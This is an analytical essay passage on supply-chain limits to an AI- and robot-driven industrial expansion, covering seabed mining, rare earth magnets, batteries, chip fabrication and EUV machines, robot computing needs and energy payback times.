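The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters under a United Nations treaty, ended its July 2026 council session without completing its mining rules. Forty-three governments support a moratorium (Hutchins, *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework... again*, 2026). The United States is not a party to the treaty and issues permits under its own 1980 law, whose standing in international law is disputed (Mongabay, *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized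 exploration contract*, 2026). The Canadian firm The Metals Company has applied under that law for an exploration licence and a mining permit. It expects a decision by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Conservation groups sued in September over the government's handling of the application (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

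The US government has also begun leasing the seabed in its own waters. In November 2026 a private company bid $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre, for exploration-only leases on 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Shortly before the auction, a judge had thrown out the fisheries agency's approval of the sale, which covered an area off American Samoa (The Northern Miner, 2026, *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific*). By the end of the month, a federal court had halted the government's Pacific plans because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered marine life (Common Dreams, 2026, *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US*).

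## Rare earth magnets and batteries

Rare earths are a group of 17 chemically similar metals. Magnets made from them are in the motors of nearly every robot joint, and one country makes almost all of these magnets. Rare earths therefore matter more to an automated economy than the cost-share rule would imply. Such an economy would use steel and copper by the million tonnes but only small amounts of rare earths, and those used in magnets sell for only about $6.4 billion a year, according to the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*.

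### What neodymium and dysprosium do

A current in a motor's copper coils creates a magnetic field, which pushes against the field of magnets on the rotating part. With stronger magnets, a smaller motor can produce the same torque. This matters especially in a robot, because the shoulder has to lift the motors in the elbow, wrist and hand. Magnets of neodymium, iron and boron are among the strongest available. Praseodymium works much like neodymium in these magnets, and together the two typically make up more than a quarter of their weight.

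The field from the coils can permanently demagnetise a magnet more easily when the magnet is hot. Magnet makers therefore replace a little of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium, which makes the magnet harder to demagnetise but somewhat weaker. Terbium is about 2.5 times as effective as dysprosium per kilogram but costs more than four times as much. In the standard recipe, a kilogram of magnet contains 28 grams of dysprosium if it is rated for 120°C and 42 grams if it is rated for 150°C.

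### The magnets in ten million robots

Published estimates put the magnets in a humanoid at 2 to 4.5 kilograms, according to Alden, in *The robot boom has a magnet problem*. The research firm Adamas Intelligence uses a figure of just over 3 kilograms. Robot makers do not disclose which grades they buy, so Alden assumes an even split between the 120°C and 150°C grades. Alden also assumes that manufacturers use half the standard amount of dysprosium, which newer production methods allow. For a robot with 3.25 kilograms of magnets, the middle of the range, this gives:

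| Material | Per robot | 10 million robots a year | World supply, 2024 | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium and praseodymium | 0.92 kg | 9,200 tonnes | 87,000 tonnes | 11% |
| Dysprosium (or terbium equivalent) | 57 g | 570 tonnes | 4,700 tonnes | 12% |

The dysprosium figure is the less certain of the two, because motors that ran one grade hotter could need up to 50 percent more.

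Denain and Rivière consider production of up to ten million humanoid robots a year plausible for the end of 2030. Robot makers could probably get a tenth of the world's supply of the rare earths they need by outbidding other buyers. At average 2024 prices, the rare earths in one robot cost about $70, so a tenfold price rise would add only about $600 to a $30,000 machine. Electric cars already use as much dysprosium and terbium as 26 million humanoids would.

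Todd's billion humanoids a year would need about 12 times the world's present supply of dysprosium. By comparison, demand for magnet rare earths has only doubled since 2015. Humanoids would also compete with other machines for these metals. The metals data firm SMM estimates in *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* that the average industrial robot uses 20 kilograms of magnets, six times as much as a humanoid. However, manufacturers are already economising on magnets. SMM expects output of industrial robots to grow by 15 percent in 2026 but their use of magnets by only 9 percent.

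### The balance problem

Rare earths occur together, in proportions that vary by deposit, so a mine cannot produce more dysprosium without producing more of the others. In 2024 the market for all rare earths was about 194,000 tonnes, of which 2,700 were dysprosium. Nearly half was cerium and lanthanum, which sell for very little. To supply magnet makers with ten times as much dysprosium from the same mix of deposits, miners would have to process almost 2 million tonnes of rare earths a year, and most of the cerium would have no buyer.

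The balance problem discourages investors today, because a mine that can sell only part of its output may lose money. An AI-directed economy could still get dysprosium, though at a high price, by storing or discarding the surplus and charging the whole cost to the dysprosium. Producing 570 tonnes of dysprosium a year, enough for 10 million robots, would mean producing about 41,000 tonnes of mixed rare earths a year. The IEA estimates that each tonne of yearly capacity costs about $100,000 at the mine and $200,000 at the refinery. Building that capacity would therefore cost about $12 billion, or 4 percent of the price of one year's robots.

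Robots would also skew demand toward heavy rare earths less than electric cars do. They would take 11 percent of the world's light magnet metals and 12 percent of the heavy ones. Electric cars take about 9 percent of magnet rare earths overall but 31 percent of the heavy metals dysprosium and terbium, because their motors run hotter and the magnets need more protection from heat.

In parts of southern China, Myanmar and Brazil, weathered granite has formed clays that hold rare earths loosely, including relatively large amounts of dysprosium and terbium. Miners can wash the metals out with a salt solution instead of crushing rock, but the solution can contaminate groundwater. Many hard-rock ores contain thorium and uranium, which end up in the waste. The IEA finds that uncertainty about how to handle this waste often delays a project more than the mining permit does, and faster work by robots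 could not resolve that uncertainty.

### From ore to magnet

Rare earth ores are plentiful. Reserves exceed 90 million tonnes, enough for seven or eight years even if output doubled every year. The metals are hard to separate from one another because they are chemically so similar. A refinery dissolves the concentrated ore and mixes it with an organic liquid that absorbs some of the elements slightly more readily than others. Each stage separates them only a little, so a plant needs dozens or hundreds of stages. Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium can require up to 40 times as many stages as light ones.

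The refinery produces pure oxides. Another plant turns these into metal, usually by passing a current through molten salt, and casts the metal into alloy flakes. The magnet factory mills the flakes to powder, presses the powder into a block in a magnetic field that lines up the grains, and heats the block until the grains fuse. Workers then cut, coat and magnetise the block.

China's share rises along the chain, and the plans of other countries get thinner.

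| Step | China's share of world output, 2024 | Share of their own demand that countries outside China and Myanmar can meet | Output expected outside China and Myanmar in 2035 (rare earth content) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | 45% | over 50,000 tonnes |
| Refining | 91% | 20% | under 40,000 tonnes |
| Magnets | 94% | 14% | 18,000 tonnes |

The last column includes projects that companies have announced but not built. Refining has begun to spread to more countries, and the leading supplier's share fell to 85 percent in 2025 as plants in the United States and Malaysia raised their output, according to Enlit World. Magnet making has spread less. In 2005 China made only about half of the world's sintered magnets, the high-performance kind, and Japan made nearly all the rest, but Japan's share is now about 5 percent.

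### Motors with less dysprosium, or none

Dysprosium use is the easiest to cut. Demagnetisation tends to start at the surfaces of a magnet's microscopic grains, so manufacturers can coat a finished magnet with dysprosium and heat it until the metal spreads along the boundaries between grains. This often halves the amount needed. Better cooling also helps, as does running robots more slowly so that their motors heat up less.

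Designers can also use smaller magnets with higher gear ratios. Alden notes that Western humanoids tend to do this, while Chinese ones tend to use large magnets and little gearing. Chinese companies can buy magnets cheaply and save money on precision reducers. The difference suggests that robot makers can to some extent replace magnets with gearing, though doing so would increase demand for reducers when those are also scarce.

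Ferrite magnets, made mostly of iron oxide, need no rare earths. They store about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size, but much of a motor is steel and copper. Alden estimates that a ferrite motor has to be about 30 percent heavier to give the same torque. If motors made up a quarter of an 80-kilogram robot, that would add 6 kilograms, plus the extra frame and battery mass needed to carry them. Ferrite would probably work for hips and knees, where most of the magnet mass is, but would be too bulky for fingers.

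Some motors have no permanent magnets and create both of their magnetic fields with electric current. They suit wheels, pumps and conveyor belts, but in a robot arm they would waste power and heat up whenever the arm held something still. About a third of battery-electric cars already use motors without neodymium magnets, and switching the rest would free enough dysprosium for tens of millions of robots.

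These options limit the damage a shortage could do. Robots would be heavier, slower or less heat-tolerant without dysprosium, and their hands would be clumsier without neodymium. Either shortage would raise the cost of automated labour, but Binder's model still gives a doubling time of a year and a half when robots and computing both cost ten times as much. However, the 30 percent estimate is for motors that keep the same torque, and nobody has shown that a humanoid built with ferrite motors works well.

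### China's export controls

China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, and some prices rose tenfold before the World Trade Organization ruled against the restrictions. Since 2023 China has also controlled exports of the technology for separating rare earths and making magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven more elements, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some car makers in the United States and Europe had to slow or stop production.

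In October 2025 China announced far broader controls. They added five elements, processing equipment and several battery materials, and would have required licences even for goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths. One of the five elements was holmium, which magnet makers had started to use in place of dysprosium after the April controls. China suspended the October controls a month later under a trade deal with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing rules remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

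China has come closer to an outright refusal in Japan's case. In January 2026 it tightened controls on goods with military uses bound for Japan. Japanese imports of dysprosium materials then fell to 13 tonnes in the first half of the year, 82 percent less than a year earlier, and none came from China in four of the six months. These figures are from Japanese customs data reported in *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which presents them as proof of Japan's dependence.

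Humanoid makers still buy very few magnets. The 16,000 robots of 2025 would have needed about 50 tonnes, while China exported 57,000 tonnes. Japan's 13 tonnes of dysprosium would be enough for more than 200,000 humanoids if car makers did not want it. Dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA, but a robot contains so little of them that the difference hardly matters to robot makers. However, a robot factory could have to stop production if a licence never arrived.

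### Building the chain elsewhere

New magnet plants opened in the United States and Estonia in 2025, and others are under construction. The IEA expects existing and announced plants outside China to produce 57,000 tonnes of magnets in 2035. That would be enough for about 17 million humanoid robots, but it would cover less than a third of the rare earth demand expected outside China even without a robot boom. Closing the whole gap, from mines to magnets, would cost about $60 billion over ten years. This is very little by the standards of an industrial explosion, and the AI industry already spends several times as much in a year.

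Funding alone would not quickly expand the production of rare earth magnets outside China. New rare earth mines there take about eight years to develop on average. Machines for refining and magnet making can take several years to arrive from the few non-Chinese suppliers. Only one of these suppliers sells the equipment for spreading dysprosium along grain boundaries, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. Refiners also lack data on how different ores behave during separation, and magnet makers rely on sintering know-how that they rarely publish.

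AGI would help most with this missing knowledge. It could design the machines and plan the experiments, but a separation plant would probably still start up as slowly as the chemical plants at nickel mines. Customers would then have to test the magnets. If robot crews built the plant and the government wanted it quickly, a reasonable guess for the first complete chain is two to three years. Later plants could copy it.

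### Batteries for robots and for the grid

Robots need far less of the world's battery supply than of its magnets. At the 0.3 kilowatts that Todd assumes for Optimus, a battery of 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) would last nearly seven hours. Denain and Rivière put world battery production at about 2 billion kWh a year, or 2,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Hence

10 million robots × 2 kWh = 20 GWh, or 1 percent of yearly output

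Giving each robot a second battery to use while the first charged would raise this to 2 percent. Production would have to reach around a billion humanoids a year to use as many batteries as the world now makes.

Storing solar power would take far more batteries. Storing 12 hours of average American electricity generation would take about 5,800 GWh of batteries, nearly three years of world production. If solar power then doubled every year, the storage it needed would also double every year.

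Known lithium reserves would last about 125 years at today's rate of extraction, but only six or seven years if extraction doubled annually. Counting all known resources, not just reserves, would add about two years to the latter figure. The nearer problem is a lack of mines. Lithium prices more than doubled between January 2025 and April 2026, partly because of demand for grid storage, and the IEA expects a shortfall in 2035. Yet lithium companies cut investment by around 40 percent in 2025, after several years of low prices.

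**Cobalt.** Nearly all cobalt is a by-product of copper and nickel mining, so its supply cannot easily grow unless production of those metals grows too. Cobalt prices rose by around 130 percent over the same period, largely because the Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted exports. Battery makers can switch to lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt or nickel and are already common. These hold less energy per kilogram, which is a drawback in a robot but hardly matters in a stationary battery.

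**Graphite.** Most lithium batteries have a graphite electrode. Companies can mine graphite or make it from carbon-rich oil residues, so geology is not much of a limit. But nearly all recent growth in refined supply came from China, and only a few companies elsewhere sell key processing equipment. Sodium-ion batteries avoid lithium and usually replace graphite with another form of carbon. They weigh more for the energy they hold, so they suit grid storage better than robots.

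Scarce materials would not make batteries prohibitively expensive. The IEA calculates that if battery materials tripled in price, electric cars and storage systems would cost only about 5 percent more. Building enough factories would be the larger task. Battery plants would probably take longer to open than car or robot plants because they have to coat long sheets of metal very evenly and keep moisture out. New plants also often scrap much of their early output. An experienced manufacturer can copy a working line, which adds to China's lead in building speed.

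Western plans have the same weakness in batteries as in magnets. Outside the leading supplier, planned production of cathode materials, which form a battery's positive electrode, is only about a third of projected lithium mining. The October export controls that China has paused cover cathode materials, graphite electrodes, and the equipment and know-how for making batteries. China has separately suspended stricter checks on graphite sales to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to the Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). It still bans sales of such goods for American military use.

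### Who would face a shortage and who a refusal

An AI-directed economy in China would mostly face physical shortages. It already has the refineries, magnet plants and battery factories, and could enlarge them with machines from its own suppliers, but ore is its weak point. Myanmar mined over 40 percent of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024 and sends them to China across a border that closed late that year because of local unrest. Congo's cobalt quota also applies to Chinese buyers. China could respond by mining its own clay deposits and making cobalt-free batteries, so these restrictions would probably slow its growth less than the time needed to open mines.

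The United States would be more likely to face a refusal to sell first. It has a large mine and a refinery for light rare earths, but hardly any dysprosium. Refineries outside China now produce about 7,800 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium a year, enough for more than 8 million humanoids if no other industry used any. American robot makers could keep those metals for hands and arms and put ferrite motors in the legs, but they would first need factories to turn the metals into magnets. Batteries could then be the harder problem, because grid storage requires thousands of gigawatt-hours, which a few substitutions would not supply. The country could instead rely on gas or nuclear power for longer.

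Japan still has companies that know how to make the best magnets, so it mainly lacks refined rare earths. Australia has large deposits but few factories. Together with Malaysia's refinery, they could cover much of the supply chain, but they would still have little dysprosium, and each country would depend on the others' consent.

A stockpile of magnet materials could cover most of the wait, but countries would have to buy it while China was still willing to sell. The dysprosium for 10 million humanoid robots would take up about as much space as one 40-foot shipping container. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could buy a year's worth of the magnet materials they now import from it for a little over $2.5 billion, and store them for about $200 million a year.

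## Chip factories

An automated economy would need two kinds of chip. Data centres run AI models on the most advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, while robots also need dozens of cheap, older-generation chips to control their motors. The advanced chips are more likely to run short, because mass-producing them depends on printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

### From bare wafer to working chip

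A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on silicon discs called wafers, usually 300 millimetres across. One machine coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film, and another projects part of the chip's design onto the film. A chemical then washes away some of the film, and other machines etch the uncovered surface, add atoms that change how it conducts, or deposit new material. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times to form the transistors and then the wiring above them.

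A wafer of advanced chips goes through thousands of steps and spends about 90 days in the fab. Other plants then test the chips, cut up the wafer and package the chips that work by mounting them on a base with electrical connections. A GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI models, also needs stacks of fast memory chips beside it, which are made in separate fabs.

Building the fab takes much longer. An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States estimates that a leading-edge plant costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. In a 2021 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, John VerWey found that fabs of all kinds took an average of about 21 months to build in Taiwan in the 2010s, 22 in China and 30 in the United States. The U.S. average had been 22 months in the 1990s.

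Most of the money spent on chip factories goes on machines. Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026) reports forecasts by the industry association SEMI that companies will spend $149 billion on equipment for 300-millimetre fabs in 2026 and $47.5 billion on construction.

A new fab produces many faulty chips at first. The share of chips that work is called the yield, and raising it on a new generation of chips has usually taken one to two years. The Samsung engineer explains that a small change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and that some defects appear only when the fab is running at high volume. Nobody can yet simulate all of this, so engineers change a setting, process real wafers and check the results. Fabs run many variations side by side and test some groups of steps separately. Problems that span the whole process still take months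 to find and fix, because if each experiment takes 90 days and depends on the last, a fab can do only four a year.

A company that decides to build a leading-edge fab will wait roughly three to six years for it to produce chips in quantity. Copying an existing fab can save some of that time. Intel has long built new plants with the same machines and settings as one that already works, so that engineers don't have to solve the same problems twice. An economy trying to grow quickly could do this on a much larger scale by building the same fab repeatedly instead of moving to a new generation of chips every two or three years.

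### Sixty-five machines a year

A fab needs light of a very short wavelength to print the finest features. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines fire a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, turning them into a hot gas that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so it must travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, which suppliers polish to nearly atomic smoothness. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more.

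The standard EUV model is called low-NA, after the numerical aperture of its optics. ASML sold 44 of these in 2025, plus four of a newer high-NA model that prints finer detail, according to *Financial performance*, part of its annual report for that year. ASML (2026) gives the company's plans for the next three years.

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | |
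| 2025 | 44 | 5% |
| 2026 | about 65 | 48% |
| 2027 (planned) | about 85 | 30% |
| 2028 (under study) | about 110 | 30% |

In April, ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 machines in 2026, and by July the forecast had risen to 65. ASML can also carry out its planned expansion without new clean rooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Both suggest that people and suppliers could produce more than they recently did, even without AGI.

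By October, ASML expected demand to exceed even these larger numbers (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). The company is now looking for ways to expand by more than 30 percent in 2028, and some customers have expressed interest in ordering for 2029 and 2030 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

If output kept growing by 30 percent a year, it would double every 2.6 years, and the number of machines in use would eventually double that fast too.

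Doubling the number of EUV machines in use within a single year would be much harder. ASML has sold roughly 300 since 2018, so it would have to make about 300 more, almost five times its output in 2026. Doubling the stock again the year after would take another 600. Output would have to rise this sharply only once, but that would be at the start, when mirror makers and other suppliers were also short of capacity.

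### Wafers, memory and packaging

SEMI (2025) forecast that the world's capacity for advanced chips (7-nanometre and newer) would rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.16 million in 2026 and 1.4 million in 2028. Growth would average about 14 percent a year, but would slow from 18 percent in 2026 to about 10 percent a year in 2027 and 2028.

Capacity for chips of all generations is growing more slowly. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) predicts an increase of 7 percent in 2026 and about 8 percent a year from 2027 to 2029, although spending on equipment is rising by 31 percent in 2026. Capacity grows more slowly than spending partly because spending covers one year's purchases, while capacity depends on all the equipment companies own. If a normal year's purchases add 7 percent to capacity, buying 31 percent more adds only about 9 percent. Newer machines also cost more for each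 wafer they process, though the chips are better.

Companies will start building 20 new 300-millimetre fabs or production lines in 2026 and 18 in 2027, according to Evertiq. The number that start operating will rise from 13 to 23. *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* (Han, 2026) reports that SEMI counts nearly 89 fabs planned or under construction for 2026 to 2030. SEMI tracks 424 existing and future 300-millimetre fabs and lines, so this construction falls far short of doubling the industry in five years.

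**Memory.** Factories can process 4.1 million 300-millimetre memory wafers a month in 2026 and should reach 4.2 million in 2027, about 2 percent more, according to SEMI figures on the trade news site EMSNow. Memory makers are raising equipment spending by 29 percent to $52 billion, and much of this presumably goes into newer kinds of memory instead of more wafers. The stacked memory that GPUs use takes up more wafer area per gigabyte than ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less wafer area for phone and computer memory.

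**Packaging.** Sales of assembly and packaging equipment rose 20.8 percent in 2025, and SEMI expects them to rise another 9.6 percent to $6.7 billion in 2026, according to EMSNow. Sales of testing equipment are growing faster and should reach $15.3 billion. Advanced packaging has at times delayed GPU deliveries, but its machines are cheap compared with those in a fab. Chip makers could therefore afford to build excess packaging capacity in advance, whereas excess fab capacity would cost far more.

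### What AGI could change in three years

The Samsung engineer considers what would happen if AI could suddenly do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The estimate starts from SEMI's 14 percent annual growth in advanced capacity and raises that rate by 20 to 30 percent, which gives 16.8 to 18.2 percent a year over the next two to three years. Capacity would then double every 4.1 to 4.5 years instead of every 5.3. After three years, capacity would be only 8 to 11 percent higher than without AGI.

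Capable humanoid robots hardly change the engineer's answer. Machines already carry and process the wafers in a modern fab, so people mostly do maintenance and repairs. A robot that confused two similar seals could ruin a lot of work, so fab owners would test robots for months before trusting them. The industry is short of technicians, but some entry-level courses take only eight to ten weeks, and AI could help train more people.

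The engineer is probably right that AGI would have a modest effect over the next three years. A fab takes three to six years to reach full production, so nearly all the chips made in that time will come from plants that already exist or are under construction. AI could diagnose defects faster in those plants and help to open some of them early, but it could do little to add machines that chipmakers had not already ordered.

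The exact figures are less reliable. The engineer calls the size of the effect a guess and, oddly, assumes that AGI's contribution would be proportional to the growth already under way. SEMI's forecast for 2026, without any AGI, was already at the top of the engineer's range for a world with AGI. ASML has also increased its output by almost half in one year. A rush to build for AGI could therefore add more than four percentage points, although most of the additional chips would arrive after the three years were over.

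The engineer would reconsider if ASML raised its output from 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. At 30 percent annual growth, reaching 200 would take a little over four years.

### What could change in ten

Binder is less worried about chips, but describes an economy that has already reorganised for growth. Chips are a small part of that economy's capital, so it can afford to pay far more for them and order them early.

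Both estimates could therefore be right, with capacity growing by less than a fifth a year until 2029, as the engineer expects, and doubling every year in the 2040s, as Binder expects.

They also imagine robots doing different work. The engineer puts them inside the fab, where little manual work is left to automate. Binder has them working throughout the supply chain, pouring foundations for new fabs, machining parts for ASML and building the plants that polish its mirrors. These jobs still require a lot of human labour, and leaving them out makes the engineer's estimate too low for anything beyond the first few years.

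Commenters on the first part of Binder's series were not convinced that money would be enough. One argued that the outcome depends on whether huge spending can make up for long lead times in such a complex industry, and thought chips might become the limit after about the fourth doubling of the economy, if not at the first. Another said that EUV machines might be hard to make in larger numbers even if ordinary chips were not.

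The commenters have found the weakest point in Binder's argument, because we can't tell from an average for all electronics how quickly one company's suppliers could grow. Suppose a new mirror factory takes two years to build, ASML then needs a year to turn the mirrors into machines, and a fab needs another two years after it receives them. If each company waits for the one before it, extra chips arrive after five years. If they all start at once, the fab's building can go up while the mirror factory is still under construction, and the chips might arrive after about three and a half years.

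Companies rarely risk building factories early now, because a factory with no customers can bankrupt its owner. SEMI expects equipment spending to fall by 6 percent in 2030 after years of growth, and suppliers remember earlier slumps. Nordqvist points out that customers who show interest in machines for 2030 have not yet bought them. A government could remove much of this caution, without any new technology, by guaranteeing to buy the output.

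Computing power can also grow faster than the number of EUV machines. If the number of machines grew at a continuous rate of 0.26 a year, and better designs raised the computing power of each wafer at a rate of 0.25 a year, total computing power would grow at 0.51 a year and double every 16 months. If AI models also became more efficient, the amount of work AI can do would double even faster.

This suggests that advanced chips would slow the early years of an industrial explosion more than Binder's averages imply, but would be much less likely to slow it permanently. The estimate would be wrong if some step in making EUV optics could not be done in many workshops at once. Published descriptions of the process don't point to such a step, but ASML's suppliers have never had to look for one.

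### Computing for 100 million robots

How soon a shortage would matter depends on how much computing robots need. At Binder's figures of 1 PFLOP/s (10^15 operations per second) for each robot and about 30 PFLOP/s for each eight-GPU server, 100 million robots working around the clock would need

100 million / 30 = 3.3 million servers, or 27 million GPUs

At Binder's price of $425,000 per server, the total comes to $1.4 trillion. Han reports that the whole chip industry will sell just over $1 trillion worth of products in 2026. (The servers would also draw about 40 gigawatts, which the grid would have to supply.)

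Chip makers publish no industry-wide count of GPUs, but their sales suggest they make roughly 10 to 20 million of this class a year. At that rate, supplying the robots would take one and a half to three years, even if nobody else bought any of these GPUs.

The demand looks much smaller when measured in wafers. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest chips, of which perhaps 40 will be good enough to sell. At one chip per GPU, 27 million GPUs would take about 670,000 wafers. That is roughly 5 percent of what the world's advanced fabs can process in a year. Most of their capacity now goes to phones, computers and other products.

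| Computing per robot | GPUs for 100 million robots | Computing cost per robot | Share of a year's advanced wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 PFLOP/s | 2.7 million | $1,400 | 0.5% |
| 1 PFLOP/s | 27 million | $14,000 | 5% |
| 10 PFLOP/s | 270 million | $140,000 | 48% |

Some recent GPUs contain two large chips, which would double the last column for the same number of GPUs. But they are more powerful, so fewer would do the same work.

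EUV machines would not be a serious obstacle at this scale. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and a machine averages 100 wafers an hour over the year, about 15 machines could print the main processors for 100 million robots in a year. The memory chips would need perhaps as many again, and ASML makes more than that in six months.

Memory could be a tighter limit. If a GPU needs 48 memory chips and each wafer yields 400 good ones, the robots would need about 3.2 million wafers, or 6 to 7 percent of a year's memory capacity. Much of that capacity makes flash storage, which GPUs cannot use in place of fast memory. Total capacity is growing by only about 2 percent a year.

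Robot makers are far from needing this much. Even 10 million humanoids a year, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for 2030, would need only 2.7 million GPUs at 1 PFLOP/s each. Gears and factories would probably limit robot production before chips do.

Chips could run short, however, if robot output keeps doubling. If industry makes 100 million robots in one year and doubles its output every year after that, then after four doublings the new robots alone would need about three-quarters of today's advanced wafers. This is also when the commenter guessed chips might start to matter. If chip capacity kept growing at its present rate, the shortage would come about a year later. At 10 PFLOP/s per robot, it would come after one doubling.

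Robots would compete for chips with the AI systems that design factories, do office work and carry out research, and there is no obvious limit to how much research AI companies would want to run. A shortage of GPUs is therefore likely well before robots could cause one, as ASML's customers are already finding. Industrial growth would then depend on whether robot owners could outbid other buyers. A robot that replaces $30 an hour of labour does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so its owner could pay several times the normal $14,000 for computing. Even with 10 PFLOP/s of computing, a robot and its share of a data centre would pay for themselves in about eight months.

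### Ways round a shortage

Existing data centres could take over some of the work. Sales of AI chips have grown so fast that most of those in use are only a few years old, and together they probably have enough computing power to run tens of millions of robots. The data centres don't need to be near the factories. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and back, which is fast enough for deciding what a robot should do next, while a small computer in its body handles balance and grip. But industry could take over these data centres only once, and their current users would lose that computing power.

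Smaller models would save more. A robot that fits the same part all day doesn't need to discuss law or write software. It could run a small model most of the time and call on a large one when something unexpected happened. If it needed the large model for only a twentieth of its working day, and the small one used 0.05 PFLOP/s, average demand would fall to about 0.1 PFLOP/s. Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain is so uncertain that the true requirement could be even lower, or far higher. This uncertainty affects the number of GPUs much more than any likely change in ASML's output does.

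Fabs can also get more output from the machines they already have. ASML (2026) says many of its upgrades are mainly software, so customers get higher output almost immediately and with little interruption. The company expects its revenue from servicing and upgrades to grow more than 30 percent in 2026. Nordqvist notes that the gain is limited because the rest of the fab has to keep pace with the faster machine.

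**Older chips for motors.** Motor controllers don't need the latest transistors. If each robot had 30 joints with one small control chip per joint, 100 million robots would need 3 billion chips. At 6,000 good chips per wafer, that is 500,000 wafers, or less than two days' output from the world's 300-millimetre fabs. The robots would also need power transistors and sensors, but industry makes most of these on old equipment too. ASML's sales of DUV lithography machines fell from 374 in 2024 to 279 in 2025, which suggests that it had spare capacity before demand recovered in 2026. Even cheap chips can run short if buyers order too few, as happened in 2021, when car makers had to stop production lines because they lacked simple controllers.

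**Older chips for AI.** The chip maker TSMC produced the A100, a leading GPU of 2020, without EUV. The A100 is about a third as fast as its successor, the H100, at the 8-bit arithmetic that AI models often use. An economy short of EUV machines could compensate by making three times as many older GPUs, which would require more wafers, memory and electricity. In Binder's model, tripling the cost of both robots and computing would lengthen the doubling time by only about 15 percent. A shortage of EUV machines alone therefore seems unlikely to stop an industrial explosion, although the additional fabs would take as long to build as any others.

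**New lithography.** Intel now uses high-NA machines to make some of its most advanced products, according to ASML. These machines can print in one exposure some patterns that would take two or more on a standard machine. But only six were sold in 2024 and 2025 combined, so they will not relieve a shortage soon. Engineers have also worked on printing chips with stamps, X-rays or electron beams. Electron beams can draw extremely fine lines without a mask, but they draw them one after another, which is far too slow for mass production unless a machine has a very large number of beams.

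The Samsung engineer sees no plausible path to a replacement for EUV. AGI might find one, since it could explore many designs at once. It would then have to build prototypes, develop light-sensitive films for them and learn to make chips with a good yield. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chip makers did not use the technology in volume until about 2019. Even if AGI did the same work in a quarter of the time, the new machines would come too late for the first few doublings.

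## How fast energy supply could reproduce itself

Many ways to work around a shortage use more energy. Older AI chips draw more power for the same work, poor ore needs more grinding, and smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity. Nothing can replace energy itself, so an economy that keeps doubling has to keep doubling its energy supply, and building power plants takes energy too.

The energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to produce the energy it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Owners who put all of that energy into new panels can add at most a tenth to their stock each day. In general,

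maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

and the shortest possible doubling time is 0.693 times the payback time, or about seven days here. It is shorter than ten days because the new panels start helping before the old ones have earned back their energy. The real doubling time would be longer, since the formula treats factories and labour as free and leaves no energy for any other use.

The energy needed to build solar farms hardly limits the growth of solar power today. A solar farm takes about a year to generate the energy used to build it, but several times as long to recoup its cost, which is mostly labour and equipment. If robots made both cheap, energy would become a more important limit on growth.

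### The slowest sector

Every industry has a payback time of this kind. Steelworks contain steel, for example, and machine tools make parts for machine tools. Binder uses the American input-output tables to calculate how long each industry would take to make enough of its own product to duplicate itself, including what its suppliers use. Binder assumes that robots do all the work, plants run nearly around the clock, and there are no construction delays. In the last column, electricity from solar farms like today's replaces fossil fuels.

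| Industry | Payback with present fuels | Payback with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 a year** | **0.48 a year** |

Electric power changes so much because a gas plant takes little energy to build and burns its fuel as it runs, while a solar farm needs nearly all of its energy before it starts running. An energy payback time of 1.6 years would limit growth to 0.64 a year even if nothing else constrained it. The whole economy grows at 0.48 a year, doubling every 17 months instead of every seven.

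Binder also tests what would happen if energy cost nothing. Growth rises from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year, which means the economy doubles every five and a half months. It goes no higher because machine tools, steel and other capital goods become the limit. Better energy technology could therefore remove the penalty for switching to solar power, but could not by itself make the economy double in weeks.

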